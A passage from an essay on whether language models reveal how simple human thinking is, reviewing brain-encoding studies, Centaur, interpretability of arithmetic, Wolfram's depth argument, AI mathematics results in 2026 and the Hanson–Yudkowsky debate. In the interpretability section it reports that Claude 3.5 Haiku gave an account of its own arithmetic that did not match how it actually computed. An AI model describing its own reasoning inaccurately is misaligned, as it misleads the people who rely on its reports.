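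Another of Block's examples is closer to the usual worry about language models. A man called Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His brilliant play is no evidence that he understands chess. A language model's output also depends heavily on other people's thinking. But Jones can only relay moves that somebody is making, whereas Keller and Eisenmann cite models that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the problems are new each year.

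### Predicting brain activity from language models

Researchers can use brain recordings to compare more than the answers that people and language models give. In a neural encoding study, people read or listen to text while a scanner or electrodes record their brain activity. A language model processes the same text, and researchers record the activity of the units in each layer. They fit a formula that predicts the response at each place in the brain as a weighted sum of the units' activity, then test it on recordings they did not use to fit it. Many researchers call the accuracy of these predictions the model's brain score.

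Martin Schrimpf and colleagues published the most cited of these studies in 2021. According to the survey *Mapping Brains with Language Models* (2023), they compared 43 models on three datasets and found that transformers did better than older designs and larger models better than smaller ones. The best model, GPT2-XL, had 1.5 billion parameters and on one dataset accounted for 100% of the variation that remained after allowing for noise in the recordings. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain activity better. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that prediction fundamentally shapes how people understand language. If so, training a machine to predict text would rely on a principle the brain already uses, which is the kind of likeness that step 3 requires.

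Two re-analyses of the same datasets have undermined this result: *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) and a larger study, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026). A major problem was how Schrimpf's team had divided the recordings. In the dataset of short passages, people read three or four sentences on a topic and were scanned after each one. Schrimpf and colleagues shuffled the scans, so some sentences from a passage were used to fit the formula and others from the same passage to test it. Brain signals recorded close together resemble each other for reasons that have little to do with the words. A formula can therefore score well just by linking a test sentence to other sentences from the same passage in the fitting data.

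To measure the effect, the critics built a baseline with no language information. It represents scans from the same passage as similar, especially those close in time, and scans from different passages as unrelated. With shuffled data, it predicted brain activity about as well as GPT2-XL or better on all three datasets. When the critics held out entire passages, sentences or stories for the test, the baseline's score fell to zero, as it should, while GPT2-XL's fell but stayed well above zero.

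Hadidi and colleagues then looked for simpler explanations of what remained. They built a model from the position of the words in the text and the rate at which words appeared. For the passages they added GloVe, which gives each word a set of numbers based on the words it usually appears near. These numbers are the same in every sentence.

| Recordings | GPT2-XL's fit that the language-free baseline reproduced, shuffled data | GPT2-XL's fit that the simple features reproduced, whole texts held out | Places where adding GPT2-XL helped significantly |
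|---|---|---|---|
| Scans of 10 people reading passages | Over 80% | Over 85% | About 3.4% |
| Electrodes in 5 people reading sentences | Over 50% | Over 80% | About 4.7% |
| Scans of 5 people hearing stories | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | None |

The raw numbers are small as well. In Feghhi and colleagues' analysis of the passages, GPT2-XL explained about 3.4% of the variation in activity in the brain's language areas. Sentence length, sentence position and fixed word meanings explained 3.2%. Combining these with GPT2-XL and two further language features explained 3.8%, so the network probably captured a little extra information.

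With whole texts held out, models that were better at predicting the next word also no longer predicted brain activity reliably better, once simple word lists such as GloVe were excluded. In the original study, untrained networks with random weights had done surprisingly well, which suggested that the transformer's design is itself brain-like. But position and word rate accounted for more than 98% of what untrained GPT2-XL could predict. Feghhi and colleagues explain that a random network can carry this information because adding up its activity over a sentence gives a larger total for a longer sentence, and because a transformer marks each word's position even before training.

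These findings cover three small datasets, and Hadidi and colleagues do not extend them to the whole field. Of the 28 studies they reviewed that used other recordings, only one had shuffled its data. Studies with more participants and longer stories often find that models that predict text better also predict brain activity better. The simple features may not be wholly trivial either. In the electrode recordings, activity at many sites rises over the course of a sentence as its meaning builds up, so a word's position may partly reflect meaning.

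*Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* gives more specific evidence of likeness. It compared the brain activity of people listening to stories with a transformer's individual attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier words. Different heads best predicted activity in different brain regions. This shared division of labour is more interesting than a single overall score for how well a model predicts brain activity.

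It is still unclear what this shows about procedure. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) compares the research with earlier work on vision, where scientists already knew the order of the main processing stages in the brain and could check whether a network's layers followed it. Researchers have no agreed map of the stages of language processing, so they cannot say what a successful match would look like. A weighted sum will predict brain activity whenever the model and the brain encode some of the same information, such as which word has just appeared, even if they use that information in quite different ways.

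### Predicting human choices

Psychologists have used experiments from their field to compare language models with people. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) report in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that models show several known signatures of human thought. One is that people find it harder to tell which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close together. Such effects are stronger evidence of a similarity to human thinking than correct answers are, because nobody asks the models to produce them.

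In other ways, language models and people differ. People tend to read a word more slowly when a language model gives it a low probability, but larger models, which predict text better, do not necessarily predict reading times better. Small changes to a test can also show that a model and a person got the same score in different ways. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model must say what that person expected to find. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, could answer such questions but made mistakes when the bag was transparent. Later work found that many of these errors disappeared when the question explained what a transparent bag implies, so the model may have had trouble reasoning about the physical world rather than about other people's beliefs.

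Shah and colleagues conclude that a good fit from one model is at most a "proof of possibility". To learn about mechanism, researchers have to compare models that differ in known ways and see which differences destroy the fit. Shah and colleagues also give more credit to models that cover many experiments at once, and cite Centaur as an example.

Marcel Binz and colleagues describe Centaur, the most ambitious of these models, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They took a language model with 70 billion parameters and trained it further on the results of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and over 10 million choices. Centaur predicts a participant's next choice from a written description of the experiment and the participant's choices so far. In nearly every case, it predicted new participants' choices better than the specialised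 theories psychologists had built for individual experiments. It also predicted choices well in some experiments unlike those it had trained on.

Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar (2025) went to the other extreme in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*. They studied tasks in which a person or an animal repeatedly chooses between options, sees whether the choice paid off, and chooses again. The standard theory says that the chooser keeps an estimate V of each option's value and corrects it after every outcome:

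new V = V + α(r − V)

Here r is the reward and α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the correction. If V is 0.5, α is 0.2 and the reward is 1, the new estimate is 0.6. Instead of assuming this rule, Ji-An and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which carry their state forward from one choice to the next, on the choices of individual people and animals. Networks with only one to four units often predicted those choices better than the standard theories and as well as much larger networks. Because the networks had so few units, the researchers could plot how a network's state changed after each outcome and read off a strategy.

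This is better evidence for human simplicity than a machine's success at the same task would be, because the tiny networks learned to reproduce people's actual choices, including their mistakes. If four units predict a person's next choice as well as a large network does, the choices probably contain little further structure. Such a result puts an upper bound on the complexity of the behaviour in that experiment. But psychologists design these experiments to be simple, with a few options and one kind of reward, so participants may be using very little of what the mind can do. Simple choices in such an experiment therefore don't show that the people making them are simple, just as simple moves at noughts and crosses wouldn't.

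The size of a successful model also reveals little about how simple or complicated human choices are. Centaur has 70 billion parameters and a tiny network has four units, yet both predict human choices well. Most of Centaur's weights come from a model that can discuss history and write software, and they need not all be relevant to a choice between two buttons.

### What researchers find inside trained networks

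Neural networks can be examined in far more detail than a living brain. Some writers think the way language models work already makes clear what such an examination would show. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describe text generation as a random walk from word to word, and argue that greater scale makes the output more like human writing without making the process more like human thinking. The description is accurate but leaves out how the network arrives at the probabilities for each step, which almost any process could produce, from a lookup to a careful calculation. Keller and Eisenmann review studies that found units responding to particular concepts and groups of units that carry out multi-step reasoning.

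The cleanest example of a learned procedure comes from arithmetic on a circle, as on a clock face. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 plus 20 is 7. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on some of the possible sums and worked out how it did the rest. At first it memorised the examples. After much more training it had found a general method, which treats each number as an angle and combines the angles with a school trigonometry identity:

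cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Here a and b are the numbers to be added and w is a multiple of 2π/113. The network then favours the answer c for which cos(w(a + b − c)) is largest, and the right answer gives exactly 1. With a single w, a wrong answer can give a value within 0.002 of that. The network therefore adds up the results for a few values of w, which widens the gap between the right answer and the others.

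In this case a simple recipe did produce a simple mechanism, which takes a few lines to write down. It also illustrates multiple realisability, because the mechanism does clock arithmetic by multiplying cosines, which is not how ordinary people do it.

Arithmetic in large language models looks much less tidy. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2025) found that the models they studied combined partial rules instead of using a general method like the one taught in school or a memorised list of sums. The models relied on a small share of their units. Each of these units responds to a pattern in the numbers, such as one number falling within a certain range, and raises the probability of answers that fit the pattern. No single rule is enough to solve the problem, but together they usually give the right answer the most support.

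In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic reported a similar arrangement in one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the one. It had presumably learned that explanation from people's writing, separately from learning to add.

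Akarsh Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, show that two networks can give the same output and differ greatly in how well organised they are. They compared small networks that each draw a single picture. Some had evolved on a website where visitors repeatedly picked the images they liked. The researchers then trained a second network by the standard method to draw each of these pictures. The evolved networks tended to have orderly parts. In one that drew a skull, changing a single weight could open or close the mouth. The conventionally trained network drew the same skull from a tangle of fragments, and similar changes distorted it. Kumar and colleagues suggest that large models may have the same defect, but this remains a hypothesis, and networks that draw one picture are very different from language models.

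A short training recipe can produce either a compact procedure or many partial ones, and the recipe alone does not determine which. The clearest examples of compact procedures come from small networks that learn one exact rule. In language models, researchers have traced only fragments of the processing, and the arithmetic they have traced consists of many small rules. This weakens the idea that a simple recipe's success must reveal a simple way of doing the task.

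The models may still work like people. Someone adding 36 and 59 in their head may also notice that the answer must be a little under 100 and must end in 5. If human thinking did resemble a language model's arithmetic in this way, the comparison in step 3 would be partly right, but it would not show that the mind is simple. The resemblance would fit at least as well with Minsky's view that people get by on a large collection of imperfect methods.

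## Depth: were the tasks easier than they looked?

Engineers choose a neural network's number of layers before training, so its depth is easy to state. GPT-3 takes about 400 sequential steps to produce a token. When Wolfram called essay writing "computationally shallower" than people had thought, he was combining this small number with his older idea that some computations have no shortcut.

### Wolfram's argument

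There is a shortcut for adding the numbers from 1 to 100. According to Wolfram, many other processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to learn how they turn out is to carry out every step. One of his best-known examples, rule 30, fills in a grid of black and white cells row by row from the top. A cell becomes black if either the cell above and to its left is black or at least one of the cells directly above and above to the right is black, but not both. Starting from a single black cell, this short rule produces a pattern that looks random.

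His argument about essays runs as follows.

1. A network learns by finding regularities in its data. An irreducible process has too few of them, so a network cannot learn to jump to the outcome.
2. The network in ChatGPT cannot work through such a process either. While it produces one token, signals only move forward and each unit acts once.
3. The network writes good essays all the same.
4. So writing an essay does not require irreducible computation.

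In Wolfram's view, ChatGPT changed only the estimate of how hard it is to write essays, because computationally irreducible processes take as much work as before and ordinary computers could always run them. He also suspects that scientists may one day write down compact "laws of thought" that the network has learned only implicitly.

Wolfram also supposes that the things people normally do with their brains avoid irreducibility. Doing mathematics in one's head takes special effort, and running a program that way is nearly impossible. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, he argues that brains and neural networks both rely on "pockets of computational reducibility", features of the world that are regular enough to predict without simulating every detail. Both can feed their output back in as input, but only to a limited extent. In people the limit is working memory, which holds perhaps five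 to seven items.

A working network directly supports the claim about tasks, but the claim about people needs other evidence, because a person might write the same essay by a much deeper route. For quick decisions, the speed of neurons provides that evidence. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, and by Wolfram's account the brain decides what to do next a few times a second. At three milliseconds a step, a third of a second allows only about 100 steps in a row. The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard made this argument in 1982. The brain probably finds the next word in a fluent sentence in fewer sequential steps than GPT-3, with far more connections working at once.

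### What one forward pass cannot do

Theorists define "shallow" precisely by asking how the number of sequential steps must grow as the input gets longer. The class TC0 contains problems that can be solved in a fixed number of steps, however long the input. In each step, many simple units work in parallel, and each can take a vote among any number of other units. The number of units may grow with the input, but only at a moderate rate. TC0 is larger than it sounds, since it includes sorting a list and multiplying two long numbers.

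*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on earlier proofs that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC0. The number of layers doesn't grow with the length of the question. Within a layer, an attention head takes a weighted average over the earlier tokens, which is a kind of vote.

A game with cups is an example of what falls outside. Five cups stand in a row with a ball under the first, and someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 4, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 5, then 1 and 3. The ball moves to position 2, then to 4, stays there during the third swap, moves to 5 and stays there during the last. If the second swap comes before the first, the ball ends at position 2 instead. So the result depends on the order of the swaps, unlike a sum, which depends only on which numbers are added and how often.

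A team can still save time by combining swaps in pairs. One member can combine the first two swaps into a single rule (a ball at 1 goes to 4, a ball at 2 goes to 1, a ball at 4 goes to 2) while others combine later pairs. They can then combine the resulting rules in the same way, so 1,024 swaps take ten rounds. Each doubling of the list adds one more round. Work by David Barrington and others in the 1980s showed that a fixed number of rounds is enough for four or fewer cups, but not for five or more unless a widely held conjecture about TC0 is false.

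Writing down intermediate steps removes the difficulty. If the model writes "2, 4, 4, 5, 5", each number depends only on the previous number and the next swap, which the model can easily look up in one forward pass. Merrill and Sabharwal proved how much a transformer gains from writing different amounts of intermediate text for an input of n tokens.

| Intermediate tokens | What the transformer can compute |
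|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Slightly more at most; they found no reasoning problem where it helps |
| About n | Any process that moves between a fixed number of states, such as the cup game |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in time that grows as a power of n |

The last row covers nearly everything that computer scientists regard as practical to compute. These results apply to idealised transformers, some with a slight change to the standard design. They prove that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

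The limit on a single pass also matters less in practice than it seems. If each round of pairing took four of GPT-3's 96 blocks, the network could fit 24 rounds and in principle follow 16 million swaps, though it is unclear whether training would ever produce such an arrangement. The limit is more severe for problems that can't be sped up by working in parallel, which are closer to what Wolfram means by irreducible. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a proof by Li and colleagues that written steps let a transformer with a fixed number of layers solve inherently serial problems. Without written steps, the number of layers would have to grow in proportion to the length of the problem.

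Wolfram's example of a network that is too shallow is a poor one. His small network made mistakes in closing brackets, which he attributed to computational depth. But bracket checking is in TC0, meaning that threshold circuits of constant depth can do it, because they can compute the running count of open brackets at every position in parallel. The mistakes therefore came from that network's size and training. A network can fail at a task that isn't too deep for it, though success does show that the task is shallow enough.

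### Loops and written reasoning

A loop that runs a hundred times does the same work as a hundred layers in a row with the same weights. The layered version needs more hardware, but it is no less capable in that time. This makes it less surprising that deep thinking came out of a network in which signals never loop back, which Hofstadter could hardly believe. If the brain really has only about 100 steps for a quick decision, its loops cannot give it much depth in that time. For longer thoughts, a language model also has a loop, through the text it has already written. The surprising part is how much the model can do in a single pass.

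Wolfram recognised this "outer loop" in 2023, though the ChatGPT he described usually answered straight away. Since late 2024, developers have trained models to write long stretches of reasoning before they answer, which undermines step 2 of his argument. A model as deep as GPT-3 that wrote 10,000 tokens of working would take about four million sequential steps, so its success would not show that the task was shallow. Wolfram's inference still holds for anything a model does well without writing out its working, and fluent prose is the best example.

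It also failed as a forecast. Wolfram wrote that a neural network could not work out results in mathematical or computational science unless it used an ordinary computing system as a tool. He thought that when a network is given the rules of a really deep computation, "it just won't work". Models now do a great deal of mathematics by writing it out, though many also use software to check the result.

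The length of a model's reasoning is not a direct measure of a task's difficulty either. In *LLM Complexity*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave five models 12 standard problems on lists of 10 to 100 numbers, with no outside tools. The number of tokens the models wrote had almost no relation to the textbook ranking of the problems by worst-case running time, with rank correlations between 0.01 and 0.21, where 1 means perfect agreement. For lists of 80 numbers, one model needed more tokens to sort them correctly half the time than to solve subset sum. Textbooks class sorting as easy and subset sum, which involves finding numbers in a list that add up to a target, as hard.

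Wu and colleagues suggest that sorting is hard for a model because it has to write out a long, exact list, in which errors accumulate. Subset sum can often be solved with a few sensible guesses. Textbook rankings of difficulty describe the worst cases, and models benefit from the easier ones. Yet largely the same tasks were hard for all five models. So some tasks are easy for language models, and neither theory nor human experience reliably predicts which ones.

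### Judging difficulty by human effort

The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This is known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that animals have had hundreds of millions of years to evolve excellent perception and movement, and that people do these things without noticing the work. Abstract reasoning is recent, and we do it slowly and badly, so it feels difficult.

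Depth may be part of the explanation. Deliberate reasoning goes one step at a time and strains working memory, whereas seeing a cup takes a fraction of a second and uses a vast number of neurons at once. People therefore notice the effort of long sequences and overlook how much processing they do in parallel. Early computers were good at long sequences but poor at parallel work, almost the reverse of people.

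Mitchell, who doubts that AI thinks as people do, made Moravec's observation into a warning in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She lists four fallacies that lead to overconfidence about AI:

- that success at a narrow task is a first step towards general intelligence
- that what is easy for people is easy for machines, and what is hard for people is hard for machines
- that a program understands or learns because its makers use those words for what it does
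- that intelligence is entirely in the brain and owes nothing to the body

Her warning about easy and hard tasks applies to both optimists and sceptics. Someone who thinks a proof must require genius because people find it difficult is making the same mistake as someone who thinks a robot will soon fold laundry because children can.

The evidence on physical skills is mixed. Machines now routinely recognise faces and transcribe speech, which Moravec's contemporaries would have found remarkable, and driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities. Versatile physical skill has come more slowly than skill with text. When Wolfram reviewed the thresholds networks had passed as they grew, he listed control of humanoid robots as still to come. But slow progress doesn't prove that physical skills need deep computation, because robots have no record of human movement to train on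 that is comparable to the internet's record of human writing.

People may also revise their opinion of a task after a machine has done it. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter credited a version of this idea to the computer scientist Larry Tesler: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Hofstadter later changed his own mind about chess. He had guessed in the book that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, but in 1996, after Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov, he told the *New York Times*, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, because a program can bypass deep thinking in chess just as an aeroplane can fly without flapping its wings.

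His two remarks make different claims. If chess doesn't require thought, the task was easier than it looked. But if Deep Blue bypassed thought, it used a method people don't use, and people may still need to think deeply to play chess.

### Mathematics as the test case

Mathematics is a good way to distinguish these possibilities because people find it hard, it takes long chains of reasoning, and computers can check the results. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, high-school problems still challenged AI in mid-2024. In mid-2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and by the end of that year AI was solving problems meant for top experts.

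Results on open problems came quickly in 2026. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that in August an internal version of the model solved ten of them using about $2,000 worth of tokens. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, showing that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. On 6 October, it released 372 results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 63% of these fully solve their problems and another 27% solve special cases. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) adds that almost all came from a single AI agent given a single prompt.

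On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. Many mathematicians considered it their field's most important open problem. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step (Aaronson 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

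djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often research papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had fallen. The total for the six months to early December was 32, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 together. Before 2026, the record for a single year was four.

**The problems may have needed less reasoning than people thought.** Leech and colleagues estimate that each of the October results took very roughly one to 20 million tokens. At the pace of ordinary speech, about 200 tokens a minute, a person thinking in words would take two working weeks to get through a million tokens and most of a working year for 20 million. A mathematician might well spend that long on one problem, so the amount of reasoning was on a human scale, and modest for questions that had been open for years. But it was not shallow in Wolfram's sense, because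 at GPT-3's depth, writing a million tokens one after another would take 400 million sequential steps.

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 results may come from the easiest tenth. The Riemann hypothesis is harder to dismiss as an easy problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that people had named it for decades as the sign to watch for. Until the proof, he says, one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easier for it. A week earlier, forecasters still expected a proof in about 2035. The proof's length suggests that the problem is deep, but a much shorter proof may exist.

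**Machines may have solved the tasks by methods that people do not use.** The Decoder's *Terence Tao proposes "artificial general cleverness" as a more honest label* reports that in December 2025 the mathematician doubted that current tools could reach true general intelligence, but thought they were achieving "general cleverness", the ability to solve complex problems by partly improvised methods. These methods might be random, rely on raw computing power or draw on tricks in the training data, and they work best when strict tests filter out the errors. Tao argued that cleverness and intelligence go together in people but have become separate in AI.

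The Riemann proof fits this description well. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). No person would find or present a proof that way.

The October results fit less well, because only 21% were counterexamples, the kind of result that brute-force search could most easily produce. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a smaller share of AI results than of human results over the past decade. Some of the methods are also familiar. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a trick of his own in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He had used it to replace one kind of geometric object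 with another from a different field.

Tao's definition counts reusing a trick from the training data as cleverness. But Sauer cites the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. If this is true, this part of the definition also describes how people do mathematics, so it can't distinguish them from models.

Tao seems to have kept part of his view. Noqta's *Terence Tao Says AI Is Clever, Not Intelligent* (2026) reports that he drew the same distinction in a March interview. In September he and 24 other Fields Medalists signed the declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), accepting that language models can solve major open problems in many fields. In an October interview with Graeme Green, published as *Meet the ‘Mozart of maths’*, he called AI "very good at mathematics" without using the word "cleverness". He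 still worried that AI can give answers "without any understanding of where the answers come from". The remaining dispute seems to be about understanding rather than the range of problems that AI can solve.

**Machines may now have the abilities of mathematicians.** Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to look back on the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest mental work. The record of 2026 supports this for solving problems that someone has already stated. Mathematicians also invent concepts, choose questions and explain why things are true, and a count of solved problems does not measure those abilities.

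The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) build their objection on this in *After Math*. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can use elsewhere. People used to get both at once, because nobody could write an enormous logical proof without first grasping why the theorem was true. De Toffoli and Duede cite a 1994 essay by the mathematician William Thurston that made the case for understanding long before any machine came close to solving these problems. This suggests they aren't raising the bar after a machine cleared it, as Hofstadter did with chess.

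The gap between the two kinds of proof now varies by result. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the clever new ideas in all 372 October papers could do all sorts of new things with them. If so, people can learn from the ideas in those papers much as they learn from one another. The 17.4 million lines of the Riemann proof may also contain such ideas, but somebody still has to find them.

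## Number of mechanisms: one learning method or many specialised parts

A mind might do many different things because one general method can learn all of them, or because it has many specialised parts that each work differently, as Minsky believed. If there is a general method, researchers could understand most of intelligence by discovering it, whereas if Minsky was right, they will have to study the parts one by one.

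A general learning method can produce specialised parts. Adults who can read have a small area on the left side of the brain that responds strongly to written words. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for evolution to have produced an area for reading it, so this area must take on the role as a child learns to read. A transformer's attention heads also specialise during training, though they start out alike. The number of specialised parts in an adult brain or a trained network therefore doesn't show how many mechanisms it started with, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

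### Two readings of AlphaGo Zero

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog in 2008 and in person in 2011, mainly about how suddenly machines might overtake people. Their answers depended on how many ideas a capable machine would need. Yudkowsky thought that about ten deep insights, and perhaps only one or two, separated the AI of the time from human-level AI. Hanson thought there were a few large insights and a great many small ones, and that most useful tools needed thousands of the small ones. He admired Cyc for the amount of knowledge collected in it, while Yudkowsky thought it had almost no knowledge of the real world.

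In October 2017, Google's AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. The earlier AlphaGo was trained on human games and had one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both jobs and started with only the rules. Before each move, a search procedure used the network to look ahead and usually found a better move than the network's first guess. Training then adjusted the network to bring its first guess closer to the move found by the search and to predict the winner more accurately. The program reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself.

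In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero's success as evidence that capable AI does not need many components from many companies. If it did, he argued, a single laboratory should not have been able to build such a program with one network. He also pointed out that DeepMind's program got better when its designers removed the knowledge of Go that players had built up over centuries. He conceded that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI, and that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself.

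Hanson replied that computer science has long had simple, general tools, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, that far exceed human ability at particular jobs. People still solve most problems with complicated combinations of these tools, and the hard part is usually managing the complexity. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool. He thought the best evidence about whether broad intelligence needs complexity was the complexity of broadly capable systems, and the human brain was arguably the only one available.

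Hanson was right that one program for one game could not settle the question, but his comparison with sorting understates how widely the method applies. A sorting algorithm only sorts, while much the same kind of network had already learned to recognise images and play Atari games. In Go, the network also replaced various other methods, reducing the number of mechanisms needed for that game. But Go was an unusually favourable case because it has exact rules and a program can generate unlimited practice games. AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II, began by imitating human players.

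By 2023, several of the two men's other predictions could be checked. Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, but Hanson did better on computing power. Yudkowsky had expected progress to come mainly from better algorithms, and he guessed that a human-level mind could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996. Hanson had said that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. That is a good description of 2012, when a network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin after a week of training on graphics chips. Over the next eight years, the computing power used in large training runs doubled about every six months. A human-level program small enough for an old desktop may still be possible, but AI progress so far has come with large increases in computing power.

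Hanson had also stressed accumulated human knowledge, and language models learn from an enormous amount of it. Yet they don't much resemble what he described either. Yudkowsky later said that GPT-3 had a simpler design and generalised more widely than even he had argued for. He made no clear prediction of this in the debate. He had said that a few insights would be enough, but a machine built on a few insights can still be intricate, as rockets are. GPT-3 combines a simple learner, which is closer to Yudkowsky's expectation, with the large stock of knowledge and computing power that Hanson emphasised.

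### Capability and complexity from 2017 to 2026

A reader of Hanson's reply said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if AI systems became more capable over many years without becoming more complex. He expected instead that engineers would have to keep adding subsystems and handling special cases, as they do in ordinary software.

The transformer was designed in 2017 for translating sentences, and the leading models still use it in modified form. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) estimates that improvements to the network and its training procedure since 2018, not counting the transformer itself with well-chosen settings, have cut the computing needed for a given performance by a factor of about ten. That is an efficiency gain of around 30% a year. Steve Byrnes is a physicist turned AI safety researcher who has never trained a large language model, and he presents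 his figures as rough.

Other estimates of progress in algorithms are far larger, including one of 22,000-fold for 2012 to 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined that figure in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Their summary, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributes most of the rest to innovations that help more as training runs grow.

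If a transformer needs a fifth as much computing power as an older design at small scale and a fiftieth as much at large scale, an engineer who only makes the transformer bigger will appear to have found an algorithm ten times better. Much of the apparent progress in algorithms may therefore come from one good idea applied with more computing power.

The design has still changed in places. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, took 2.8 million chip-hours to train. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion, took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* attributes DeepSeek's lower compute use to three changes, one of which is a mixture of experts. This replaces one large block of units with many smaller blocks and sends each token to only a few of them. Unlike the specialists in Minsky's society, the blocks all have the same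 design, and training makes them different.

Karpathy's nanochat matches GPT-2, a 2019 model, on a set of tests of reasoning and knowledge. Karpathy puts its training cost at $73, against about $43,000 for GPT-2, a 600-fold drop. Byrnes suggests that this combines a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from code that makes better use of the chips, and 8 from better training text. This split is a guess, but it is plausible because GPT-2 learned from web pages linked on Reddit, while nanochat learned from a carefully selected collection of educational pages.

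These figures concern the cost of reaching a given level. They don't cover the methods that engineers have added since.

| | Around 2018–2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Transformer | Transformer, with cheaper attention and often a mixture of experts |
| How weights change | Small steps that lower a penalty | The same |
| What training rewards | Predicting the next token | Predicting the next token, then pleasing human raters, then solving problems that a program can check |
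| How people use it | The model answers directly | The model may reason at length, use tools and work for hours as an agent |

The row on training rewards is the most serious problem for the view that only scale has mattered. In the last stage, a model attempts problems such as calculations or programming exercises, a program checks the results, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. Byrnes lists such stages separately because he doesn't think they can be measured as gains in efficiency. In the discussion of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, a reader objected that they can. A small model with these stages can match a much larger one without them, and they made possible advanced mathematics and programming that were far beyond GPT-3. The objection is a good one, and capability did not rise through next-token prediction alone.

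Agent software adds another kind of part, which engineers design by hand. Ordinary programs pass the model files, run its code and return the results, and the model can use tools such as search engines and proof checkers. It is hard to say how much of the recent progress depends on this software. Almost every result in OpenAI's October mathematics came from one agent with one prompt, so those results did not need an elaborate organisation of agents.

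Strictly, the record fails the reader's test, because the systems of 2026 have more training stages and more surrounding software than those of 2017. But engineers have added only a handful of parts, while the tasks have expanded from translating sentences to proving theorems. If every broad ability needed its own designed mechanism, engineers should have had to add hundreds. The networks may have formed hundreds of mechanisms during training, as the many partial rules they use for arithmetic suggest, but nobody had to design them.

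### Is the cortex one circuit repeated?

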